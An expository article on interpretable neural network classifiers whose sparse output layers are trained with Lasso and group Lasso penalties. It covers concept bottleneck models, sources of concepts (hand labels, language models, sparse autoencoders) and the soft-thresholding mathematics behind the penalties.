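# Interpretable neural networks with Lasso and group Lasso output layers

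## What a sparse output layer is and why it is meant to be readable

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species. Nearly all of its arithmetic happens in a long stack of layers that no person can follow. The last layer is much simpler: it multiplies a list of numbers by fixed weights and adds the products into one score per class, which a person could in principle check by hand. Some researchers who want classifiers that people can understand have therefore tried to shorten this output layer (also called the final or decision layer) until a person can read it.

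A sparse output layer has mostly zero weights, which leaves fewer weights to read. Two penalties from statistics, the Lasso and the group Lasso, produce such layers during training. The Lasso sets individual weights to exactly zero. The group Lasso sets whole groups of weights to zero, so it can remove an input from every class at once.

### Features in, scores out

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a deep network as two parts joined end to end, a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer". The extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, the features. The output layer turns the features into scores. For class $c$ the score is

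$$s_c = \sum_j w_{cj} f_j + b_c$$

where $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for this input, $w_{cj}$ is the weight from that feature to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

The features in an ordinary network have no names. A concept is a feature tied to a human-readable name, such as "red beak". A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts, then predicts the class from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one in *Concept Bottleneck Models* using 11,788 bird photographs. Their network predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer maps those to 200 species.

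A smaller, invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has four concepts and two classes, cardinal and gull, and receives one photograph.

| Concept | Value in this photo | Weight for cardinal | Product | Weight for gull | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red beak | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Head crest | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Webbed feet | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
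| Grey wings | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Constant | | | 0.2 | | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **2.9** | | **−0.05** |

The products explain the decision for this one photograph. The cardinal score is high mostly because of the beak and the crest, and the hint of grey in the wings lowers it slightly. The weights describe the classes in general and can be read without a photograph. According to them, a cardinal is a bird with a red beak, a crest and no grey wings, and webbed feet do not affect its score.

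The prediction depends on the gap between the two scores, so someone who looks only at the products for the winning class can misjudge which feature mattered most. The beak contributes most to the cardinal score, but the crest contributes more to the gap. The crest adds 1.2 to the cardinal score and subtracts 0.8 from the other score, which widens the gap by 2.0, while the beak widens it by 1.8.

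Both readings are possible with real models. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on skin-lesion images. It wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma for one image, where it had given a high value to the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that concept to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class. They also read the weights of their ImageNet model and found that "modem" and "radio" share concepts for ports, switches and antennas, but differ in that the modem has indicator lights and the radio has control knobs.

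Their diagrams also contain entries such as "NOT concept", which do not appear in the toy table. Researchers usually rescale each feature so that its average over the training images is zero. A concept that is weaker than average in an image then has a negative value, which raises the score when multiplied by a negative weight, so the absence of webbed feet can count in favour of a cardinal.

### Why the sum has to be short

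Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can interpret a linear sum. Its inputs correspond to something observable, each weight gives the sign and size of its input's effect, and the terms add, so one input's effect does not depend on another's. They also require the number of concepts to be small.

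In an ordinary image classifier, each class score is still a weighted sum of features, but the features have no names and there are many of them. The widely used ResNet-50 network computes 2,048 features. When it is trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of some 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, every class has a weight on every feature, for a total of more than two million weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) went further and denied that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, since one with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

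The argument for sparsity assumes that a person can understand a decision only if the features are understandable and very few of them enter into it. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) states both conditions. Meeting one does not ensure the other. A sum of three features is still uninformative if the features have no clear meaning, and a sum of 2,000 well-named concepts is too long to follow. Penalties on weights control only the number of features. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) also treats the form of an explanation's basic units and their number as separate factors, and raises the question of whether people can handle as many rich units as simple ones.

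Showing people only the largest terms of a dense layer is a poor substitute for making the layer sparse. Wong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by letting each class use only its ten features with the largest weights. The dense layer's accuracy fell from 74.03% to 58.46%. It still reached 55.22% with every feature except those ten, so the ten hardly stood out from the rest. A sparse layer on the same features started slightly lower, at 72.24%, but kept 69.78% with its top ten and fell to 10.84% without them. A list of the top ten therefore describes most of what the sparse layer computes.

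Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, ran a similar test on concept bottleneck models for birds, keeping only the five largest weights per class. This changed between 49% and 98% of the predictions in three earlier models with no limit on sparsity. It changed only 0.12% in their own model, but they had trained that model to average five weights per class, so there was almost nothing to remove. The results for the earlier models are more informative, because they show that the five largest weights were often not enough to reproduce the prediction. *CI-CBM* (2026) illustrates the same problem on a single image, where each of the top concepts in a dense output layer contributes only marginally and the remaining concepts together outweigh them.

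Norrenbrock and colleagues aim for five features per class. They cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing, which gives a range of seven plus or minus two. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) cites the same paper. Miller did not study classifiers, so the range is best taken as a rule of thumb. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) offers more direct evidence for keeping models small. In its user study, people became slower and less accurate as the number of operations in a model grew.

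### Three counts that are easy to confuse

"Few features" can refer to three quantities. *Features per class* is the average number of non-zero weights per class. *Total features used* is the number of features with a non-zero weight for at least one class. *Concepts per decision* is the number of concepts that account for most of the score on a single input. In the bird table, each class has three non-zero weights, so there are three features per class. Each of the four concepts has a non-zero weight for at least one class, so the total is four. The beak and the crest together make up 91% of the cardinal score, measured by the absolute values of the products, so that decision uses two concepts.

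With more classes and more features the counts can move far apart.

| Output layer | Features per class | Total features used | Concepts per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 2,048 | up to 2,048 |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues, free choice among 2,048 features | 5 | 719 to 912 | 5 or fewer |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues, choice among 50 features | 5 | up to 50 | 5 or fewer |
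| Invented fruit classifier with three classes | 40 | 120 | 5 |

The second and third rows both use five features per class, but they differ in how much work they take to interpret. Somebody has to find out what every feature means, which is feasible for 50 features and a large project for 700. However, using the smaller pool reduced accuracy on the bird photographs. The dense network of Norrenbrock and colleagues reached 86.6%, the layer with five features per class from the full pool reached 86.5%, and the one restricted to 50 features reached 84.0%. Cutting the features per class therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and cutting the total lowered it by another 2.5.

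A dense layer on top of a tiny pool of features also uses few features per class, but it can make the classifier much less accurate. When Srivastava and colleagues limited an earlier method of this type to five concepts in total, it classified 3.77% of ImageNet images correctly. Their own model, which also used five concepts per class but could use different ones for different classes, classified 59.74% correctly.

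The fruit classifier in the last row follows an argument by De Santis and colleagues. In ImageNet, peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field belong to the same class. Such a varied class may need many concepts, even though each photograph needs only a few. A limit on concepts per class prevents this, and it is most restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes and five concepts per class, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the number of concepts per decision. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) also reports a version of this number, the average number of concepts needed to reach 0.9 of the original score.

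A zero weight always gives a zero product, so the number of concepts per decision, averaged over all classes, cannot exceed the number of features per class, which cannot exceed the total. A small total therefore keeps the other two counts small, but a model can use few concepts per decision and still be large. The Lasso and group Lasso penalize weights, so they act directly on the total and on features per class, and affect concepts per decision only as a consequence. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) treats this as a defect, because a penalty on weights switches a concept off for all images or for a whole class. Its method selects concepts separately for each image.

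### Predicting what the model will do

A short sum may look readable without helping anyone. One way to check is to measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output from what they are shown of the model. The person has to predict the model's mistakes too, so knowing the right answer is not enough. Under Lipton's strict version, a person must be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use a looser version that requires only correct predictions of the model's output on new inputs, and they separate two tasks. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an input with its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version.

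The forward task is trivial if the explanation reveals the answer. For example, anyone who sees the product columns of the bird table knows that the prediction is "cardinal". Hase and Bansal therefore show people explanations for one set of examples and test them on another.

The counterfactual task shows a limit of the output layer. If the value of "red beak" drops from 0.9 to zero, we can calculate exactly from the table that the cardinal score falls to 1.1 and is still the highest. If somebody repaints the beak in the photograph, we can't calculate the new scores from the table, because the new pixels may change all four values. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction when they stress that they edit the predicted concept inside the model, not the concept in reality.

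*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that simulatability tests measure usefulness, not faithfulness to the model's internals. A person might predict a model's outputs well from a false explanation of how it works.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* defines local interpretability as understanding the result on a specific input and small deviations from it, and global interpretability as understanding the whole trained model. A sparse output layer helps with both, but to different degrees. Wong and colleagues found accurate ImageNet layers with about 20 features per class. Each class score is then a sum of about 20 products, which a patient reader can check, but the whole layer still has around 20,000 non-zero weights. A layer with five features for each of 200 bird species has 1,000. Norrenbrock and colleagues print such a matrix as a picture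 and check parts of it against bird anatomy. For example, one feature that tracks needle-shaped bills has a non-zero weight for all four species in which that bill shape is common.

### Readable by design, but only at the last step

A model with a sparse output layer is "self-interpretable" in the terminology of *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025). Other names are "ante-hoc" and "inherently interpretable". Post-hoc methods instead leave the network as it is and add an explanation afterwards. The standard example is LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, which hides random parts of one input (patches of an image, words of a text), records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model to those records. LIME uses the Lasso to choose which parts to include in the linear model.

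The two approaches can thus show a reader very similar lists of weighted terms. LIME's terms approximate the network near one input, whereas the terms of a sparse output layer are the network's last step, and the score is exactly their sum. Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation rests on this difference. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10%. An explanation may also use different inputs from the model. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation could reproduce the predictions well by using race, even though the model never uses it.

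This advantage does not extend to the layers that compute the features, which are as opaque as in any other network. De Santis and colleagues make the same point about concept bottleneck models in general, where the final layer is interpretable but "the concept prediction remains a black-box". Wong and colleagues had to use post-hoc tools, including LIME, to find out what the unnamed features in their sparse layers respond to.

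Shortening the sum further does not guarantee that each feature has a clear meaning. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, start from a model with at most five features per class and only zeros and ones as weights. When they trained it on a mixture of bird and car photographs, some single features responded to both birds and cars. Naming a feature does not guarantee that it measures what the name says, either. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a 2026 paper on the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, describes how a "curved beak" score can come from cues to the species elsewhere in the image. The output layer then learns to use that score as evidence of the species. The score's contribution to the sum would still be calculated correctly, but a birdwatcher who took it for a statement about the beak would be mistaken.

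## Where the interpretable features come from

Some methods with a sparse output layer use whatever features a network has learned and interpret them afterwards. Others train features to match named concepts, which requires choosing the concepts and labelling which training images show each one. People can do both, but labelling is slow, so most recent methods use other AI models instead.

| Source of the features | Who or what picks the concepts | Who or what labels the images |
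|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No one in advance | No one |
| Hand labelling | Experts | People |
| A language model's list | The language model | An image-text model or an object detector |
| A sparse autoencoder | The trained network, whose features the autoencoder splits up | No one, or a model that accepts images and text |

### Unnamed features

Wong and colleagues build their sparse layers on the unnamed features of an ordinary trained network. This requires only class labels, but someone must then find out what each feature responds to.

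One way to interpret a feature is feature visualization, a search for an image that gives the feature as high a value as possible. A program adjusts the pixels step by step, and the resulting picture hints at what the feature detects. With ordinary networks, the search tends to produce fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to a person. Penalizing such patterns helps, but the pictures often remain hard to interpret. Most of the pictures that Wong and colleagues present therefore come from networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to an image. These networks have clearer features but are less accurate. With a dense output layer, the one Wong and colleagues used reached 61.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about 13 percentage points below the standard network.

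The other tool is LIME, which they apply to a feature instead of a prediction. They run it on the test image with the highest value for the feature to see which parts of the image produced that value. For text, they average each word's LIME weight over all the sentences that contain it and draw the top 30 words as a word cloud. In a sentiment classifier, the sparse layer's top features for positive sentiment responded to positive words, but the dense layer's second most important feature for positive sentiment responded to negative words.

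Both tools show what pushes a feature to its highest values, but the viewer has to put that into words, and two viewers may choose different words. A feature that responds to two unrelated things can also look clear in a single picture. The figures show only one LIME image per feature, though the authors found that adding more gave much the same impression.

### Hand-labelled concepts

Naming the concepts before training avoids this guesswork. Koh and colleagues did so for the bird photographs and for 36,369 knee X-rays, where radiologists had already graded ten signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs. Call the part of the network that predicts concepts $g$ and the part that turns concepts into a class $f$. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

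- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the true concepts, and joins them only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term penalizes errors on the class $y_i$ of image $x_i$, the second penalizes errors on the image's concepts $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the concept errors.

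The choice of training method matters because $g$ makes mistakes. Suppose it often misses head crests. Independent training weights the crest as if it were always labeled correctly. Sequential training gives it less weight because the predicted crest is a poor predictor of species. Joint training can also change the crest feature itself to make it more useful for telling species apart, even if it then detects crests less accurately.

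| Training on bird photographs | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept error in the last row comes from linear models that Koh and colleagues fitted to the standard network's internal values, to test whether those values encoded the concepts even without concept training. They did so only partly, which supports training on the concepts directly.

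Joint training looks best in the table, but its results depend on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was too low on the X-rays, the features drifted away from the radiologists' signs, and replacing the predicted values with the true ones made the final grade slightly less accurate. With suitable settings, correcting two of the ten signs cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Independent training gained the most once all ten were correct. These X-ray models used a small non-linear network for $f$. Corrections helped less when $f$ was a linear layer, and the researchers could not explain why. This is a problem for anyone who wants a linear output layer so that people can correct the concepts.

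Labels are expensive, and their quality is also a problem. According to De Santis and colleagues, a single non-expert labelled each attribute in the bird dataset, and some attributes are subjective, such as whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", including one whose wings are out of view. The label then describes the species rather than the photograph, so a network can get it right by recognizing a crow. The low concept errors in the table partly reflect this ability to recognize species.

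### Concepts from a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed the need for human concept labels. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For a goldfish, the answers included "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail".

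The raw list of concepts is noisy, so the researchers filter it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes such as automobile, horse and deer, the list had 177 concepts before filtering.

| What the filter removes | Examples from CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Names longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Names too close to a class | "a car", "a horse" | 164 |
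| Near-duplicates of another concept | "the ocean", next to "the sea" | 154 |
| Concepts that seem absent from the training images | "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
| Concepts that the network's features cannot reproduce | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

The filter for absent concepts is rough. It dropped "legs" from the concepts for a dataset with many images of horses and deer. The filter relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that scores how well any text fits any image, and CLIP gives low scores on images this small.

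CLIP also takes the place of the human labeller. For every concept, it scores all the training images. A new linear layer on top of the network then learns to produce values that follow those scores. Let $q$ be the layer's values for one concept across the training images and $p$ CLIP's scores for the same images, both rescaled to average zero and standard deviation one. Training maximizes

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q^3 \cdot p^3}{\lVert q^3\rVert \, \lVert p^3\rVert}$$

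where the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing makes the images with extreme values dominate the comparison. Concepts with a similarity below 0.45 on validation images drop out, which is the last filter in the table. A sparse output layer goes on top.

Filtering the concept list barely changes accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.6% with no filters and 86.3% with all of them. But without filters, its three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain nothing because they only restate the class. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between lists either. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a new list for ImageNet, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, yet the explanations for the same images used partly different concepts, and the concepts they shared had different contributions. A reader who sees one of these explanations can't tell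 that another list would have produced a different one.

Online workers checked the names by viewing the ten images with the highest values for each of the 4,505 concepts in the ImageNet model. They agreed that the name fitted in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for names that a program had attached to the ordinary features of a ResNet-50. Four of the authors rated a sample without knowing which model each feature came from. They gave both models lower ratings but also preferred the concept layer. Its advantage is modest, and the test covers only the top ten images, where the cubed similarity most strongly rewards a match. The test gives little evidence about middling values, which also enter the sum.

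A more basic problem is that a language model can list things that no photograph shows. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" and "location" among the label-free concepts. For photographs of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models often listed concepts that were not visual, such as "warm to the touch", or absent from the data, such as "medical report". CLIP still returns a score for "warm to the touch", and a layer trained on such scores learns some visual pattern unrelated to temperature. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend using human labels for medical data where they exist, because CLIP is weaker on such data.

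Two later methods tie the concepts more closely to the image. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) keep the label-free list but draw a red circle on the image, one grid point at a time, and have CLIP score each version. They train a layer on these scores to produce a map for each concept, then condense each map into one value for the output layer. A user can check the map to see whether a high value for "red beak" came from the beak or from the background.

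Srivastava and colleagues use Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a text description. In their method, VLG-CBM, a concept counts as present if the detector draws a sufficiently confident box, and concepts that never get a box are removed. A new layer then learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. The filtering should remove non-visual concepts, provided the detector doesn't draw confident boxes for things that aren't in the image. When De Santis and colleagues applied a version of the method to skin lesions, its explanation of one melanoma still included "cancer" and "pathological entity".

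VLG-CBM searches each image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If "red beak" is listed only for cardinals, only photographs of cardinals can get that label. De Santis and colleagues object that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. They therefore compare their own method with a "class-agnostic" variant of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept. They estimate that this search would take about 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet.

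### Concepts from inside the network

All these lists can include concepts that the network can't detect or that are useless for the task. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order by first extracting what the network already computes and only then looking for names. It is a second, small network that takes the features $a$ and turns them into a list of units $h$, few of which are active for any one image. From these units it tries to rebuild the original features as $\hat a$. Training minimizes

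$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the units. This is the same kind of penalty as the Lasso, but it acts on the units' values for each image and not on the weights of an output layer. The hope is that a feature that responds to several unrelated things splits into units that each respond to one.

*Discover-then-Name* trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features. Each unit has a vector that describes what it adds to the reconstructed features. Because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, the method can compare this vector with the vectors of words, and it names the unit after the closest of the 20,000 most frequent English words. Naming the units requires no labelled images or hand-written list of concepts, and the same units were used for four datasets.

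The vocabulary limits how accurate the names can be. When the researchers removed "bridge" from it, two bridge units received the names "prague" and "lisbon" instead. In their user study, units that lay far from any word in the vocabulary often had no consistent meaning. The units also reflect CLIP's general knowledge, which may not suit a specialized task. When De Santis and colleagues tried the method on a melanoma image, the two largest contributions came from units named "magnesium" and "ted".

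The M-CBM pipeline starts with a network already trained for the task, which can be a network other than CLIP. Its autoencoders had 512 units for the bird and skin-lesion networks and 8,192 for ImageNet.

They then prune "dead" units, which never activate on any training image, and units that almost never activate. To choose the cutoff, they feed the rebuilt features back into the original network and measure how much of its performance remains, on a scale where the original features score 100% and all-zero features score 0%. They allow pruning to lower this score by at most about one percentage point. In practice, it lowered the score by less than 0.2 points on every dataset.

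Next, GPT-4.1, which accepts images as well as text, names each remaining unit. It gets 10 images that activate the unit strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and 10 that do not activate it. Half of the non-activating images are random and half closely resemble the activating ones, so a vague name will not separate the two sets. The prompt forbids class names. Units with nearly identical names are merged into one concept.

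De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis about the unit, so they train a new linear layer on the original network to predict the named concept, rather than passing the unit's value to the output layer under that name. GPT-4.1 provides the training labels by marking about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. Up to 500 are among those that activate the unit most, and an equal number do not activate it, with both sets spread across the classes. GPT-4.1 labels 25 images at a time in a five-by-five grid, next to a second grid with the 25 images that activate the unit most. When learning a concept, the linear layer skips any image that has no label for it. The last step is a sparse output layer, fitted with the solver of Wong and colleagues.

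The finished model's features thus predict GPT-4.1's answers to questions about an image. The autoencoder's units were used only to choose those questions and are not part of the model.

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the original network | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Autoencoder units | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Average active units per image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
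| Final concepts | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Approximate labelling cost | $39 | $10 | $370 |

Labelling a concept costs 14 cents and takes about two minutes, and naming it adds another 2 cents. No single autoencoder setting worked for all three datasets, so the researchers still had to tune the autoencoder for each and inspect a sample of units by eye. The highlighting can also mislead GPT-4.1. In the skin-lesion model, some concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone, probably because the highlighted region included the skin around the mole.

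### How well M-CBM predicts its concepts

De Santis and colleagues use ROC-AUC to measure whether a layer has learned its concepts. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher value than a random image without it, so guessing scores 50%. On birds, M-CBM averaged 90.0% and the class-agnostic variant of VLG-CBM averaged 62.0%. For the worst tenth of concepts, the scores were 79.1% and 45.6%. The gap was smaller on skin lesions, at 80.6% against 73.4%. M-CBM scored 88.9% on ImageNet, where the variant required too much computation to run.

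M-CBM is scored on predicting GPT-4.1's labels for its own concepts, while VLG-CBM is scored on predicting Grounding DINO's labels for a different list of concepts. The authors point out that a high score shows the labels are consistent and learnable, but doesn't show they are correct. M-CBM's labelled images also come from the two ends of a unit's activation range, which may make them easier to tell apart.

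Another of their experiments suggests that much of the gap comes from the labeller. When they reran the pipeline with the open-source model InternVL3.5 instead of GPT-4.1, M-CBM's score on birds fell from 90.0% to 74.5%, removing more than half of its lead over VLG-CBM. InternVL3.5 also gave more generic names, so more units merged, and the bird model had 195 concepts instead of 278. Extracting concepts from the network may well help, but these comparisons do not separate that benefit from the effect of a better labeller.

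GPT-4.1's labels are also far from perfect. On bird photographs that people had already labeled for 293 attributes, its labels matched the human ones 69.5% of the time when it was given reference images and 65.9% when it was given only the name, where chance would give 50%. Showing it one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but labeling ImageNet that way would have cost $9,250 instead of $370. Some of the disagreement surely comes from noise in the human labels.

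They also tested whether bad reference images corrupt the labels, by replacing 5 of the 25 with images of some other attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of the photographs that showed this other attribute, against 19.8% of ordinary photographs without the concept. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the labels depend more on the concept's name than on the images. But with only 293 photographs showing the other attribute, the test could easily have missed a difference of this size. The 19.8% is arguably more worrying, because it means that even with mostly sound references, GPT-4.1 reported a concept in about one in five photographs where people had labeled it absent.

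### The same layout for text

Language models can also have a concept layer. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) trains such models on texts labeled with concepts, much as Koh and colleagues did with images. The concepts can take more than two values. For example, "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown.

Text Bottleneck Models, an earlier method, has GPT-4 judge every concept in every text and trains a linear predictor on the answers. These labels are expensive because each text takes several GPT-4 queries, so the method's developers applied it to only 250 texts from a dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) does without GPT-4's labels, handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts, and extends the layout from classifying text to generating it.

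Most of these methods have a single concept stage near the output, so everything before it stays opaque, as in image models. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead places concept stages at several layers of a language model, so an auditor can read concepts before the last step.

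## How Lasso and group Lasso remove inputs

The bird model of De Santis and colleagues has 278 concepts and 200 species, so its output layer has 55,600 possible weights. Ordinary training leaves almost all of them non-zero. Even a concept unrelated to a species will correlate slightly with it in the training photographs, so a small weight on that concept slightly lowers the training error. The Lasso and the group Lasso add a penalty for non-zero weights, so a weight stays non-zero only if it lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

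With a penalty, training minimizes

$$E(W) + \lambda\,P(W)$$

where $W$ holds the output layer's weights, $E$ is the prediction error on the training data, $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets the price. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. Above some value of $\lambda$ every weight is zero, and the model can predict only from its constants, which the penalty normally leaves out. Researchers pick a value in between. It may be the one with the best accuracy on data they held back, or a larger one that gives a shorter sum.

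### The Lasso's rule for a single weight

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the Lasso for linear regression. He minimized the squared error while keeping the sum of the absolute weights below a limit. Charging for that sum gives the same solutions, and the penalty is then

$$P(W) = \sum_c \sum_j |w_{cj}|$$

To see where the zeros come from, hold every weight fixed except one, $w$. Suppose the error is lowest at $w = z$ and rises as $\tfrac12 (w-z)^2$ on either side. Training then has to minimize

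$$\tfrac12 (w-z)^2 + \lambda |w|$$

If the best $w$ is positive, the slope $w - z + \lambda$ must be zero there, so $w = z - \lambda$. This is positive only if $z$ is larger than $\lambda$. If the best $w$ is negative, the same reasoning gives $w = z + \lambda$, which requires $z$ to be below $-\lambda$. When $z$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, neither case is possible and only $w = 0$ remains. In one formula,

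$$w = \text{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With a threshold of 0.10, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and a weight of 0.08 becomes exactly zero. Keeping the 0.08 would reduce the error by 0.0032 but add 0.008 to the penalty. Even a weight of 0.01 would reduce the error by only 0.00075 and add 0.001 to the penalty.

With a squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} w^2$, as in ridge regression, the solution is instead $w = z/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.10$ the two weights become 0.273 and 0.073. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 reduces them to 0.027 and 0.007, but no value of $\lambda$ brings either to zero. The slope of the squared penalty is $\lambda w$, which vanishes as $w$ gets small, so removing the last bit of a weight barely reduces the penalty. The absolute-value penalty can remove a weight because its slope stays at $\lambda$ however small the weight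 gets.

Tibshirani uses a geometric argument with two weights to show why the Lasso sets some weights to zero. The Lasso limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. The pairs of weights within this limit form a square standing on one corner, and one of the weights is zero at each corner. Pairs with equal error form ellipses around the unpenalized solution. The Lasso solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the square, and this point is often a corner. Limiting the sum of the squared weights instead gives a circle, which has no corners, so the solution rarely has a weight of exactly zero.

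The formula is exact only when the features are uncorrelated. Otherwise $z$ for one weight depends on the current values of the others, and a solver can go through the weights repeatedly, applying the rule to each, until they settle. The features also need a common scale. A concept recorded from 0 to 100 needs a weight 100 times smaller than the same concept recorded from 0 to 1, so the Lasso would charge 100 times less for it. Tibshirani therefore rescales every feature to the same spread first. (If the network is still learning its features, it can undo this by making a feature larger and its weight smaller.)

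### The group Lasso's rule

The group Lasso applies the same idea to a list of weights. Its penalty adds up the lengths of the groups:

$$P(W) = \sum_g \lVert w_g \rVert_2, \qquad \lVert w_g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}$$

Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, credit the formula to a 1999 thesis by Bakin and derive a simple rule for solving it. Let $z$ now be the list of weights that would minimize the error for one group. Training minimizes $\tfrac12 \lVert w - z\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert$. If the best $w$ is not all zeros, the slope condition is

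$$w - z + \lambda \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} = 0$$

The fraction is a list of length one pointing in the same direction as $w$. So $z$ points in the same direction too, and is longer than $w$ by exactly $\lambda$. The penalty therefore shortens the group by $\lambda$ without turning it:

$$w = \max\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert z \rVert},\ 0\right) z$$

For example, the group (0.30, 0.40) has length 0.50. A threshold of 0.10 multiplies both weights by 0.8, giving (0.24, 0.32), and a threshold of 0.50 or more sets both to zero. Because the rule multiplies every weight in the group by the same number, even a tiny weight stays nonzero unless the whole group is set to zero. For a group with one weight, the rule is the same as the Lasso's.

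Large groups are more likely to be kept under this formula, because a hundred negligible weights of 0.05 together have the same length as a single weight of 0.50. Yuan and Lin compensate by multiplying $\lambda$ by the square root of the group's size. If all groups are the same size, this only rescales $\lambda$.

### What can form a group

In an output layer, the natural group is one feature's weights to all the classes. If the weight matrix has features in rows and classes in columns, each group is a row. Simon, Friedman and Hastie (2013) use this grouping for multinomial regression in *A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression*. Like the output layer of a neural classifier, multinomial regression converts a linear score for each class into probabilities. They criticize the plain Lasso because it may select very different features for each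 class. When each row is a group, a feature is either available to every class or removed from the model.

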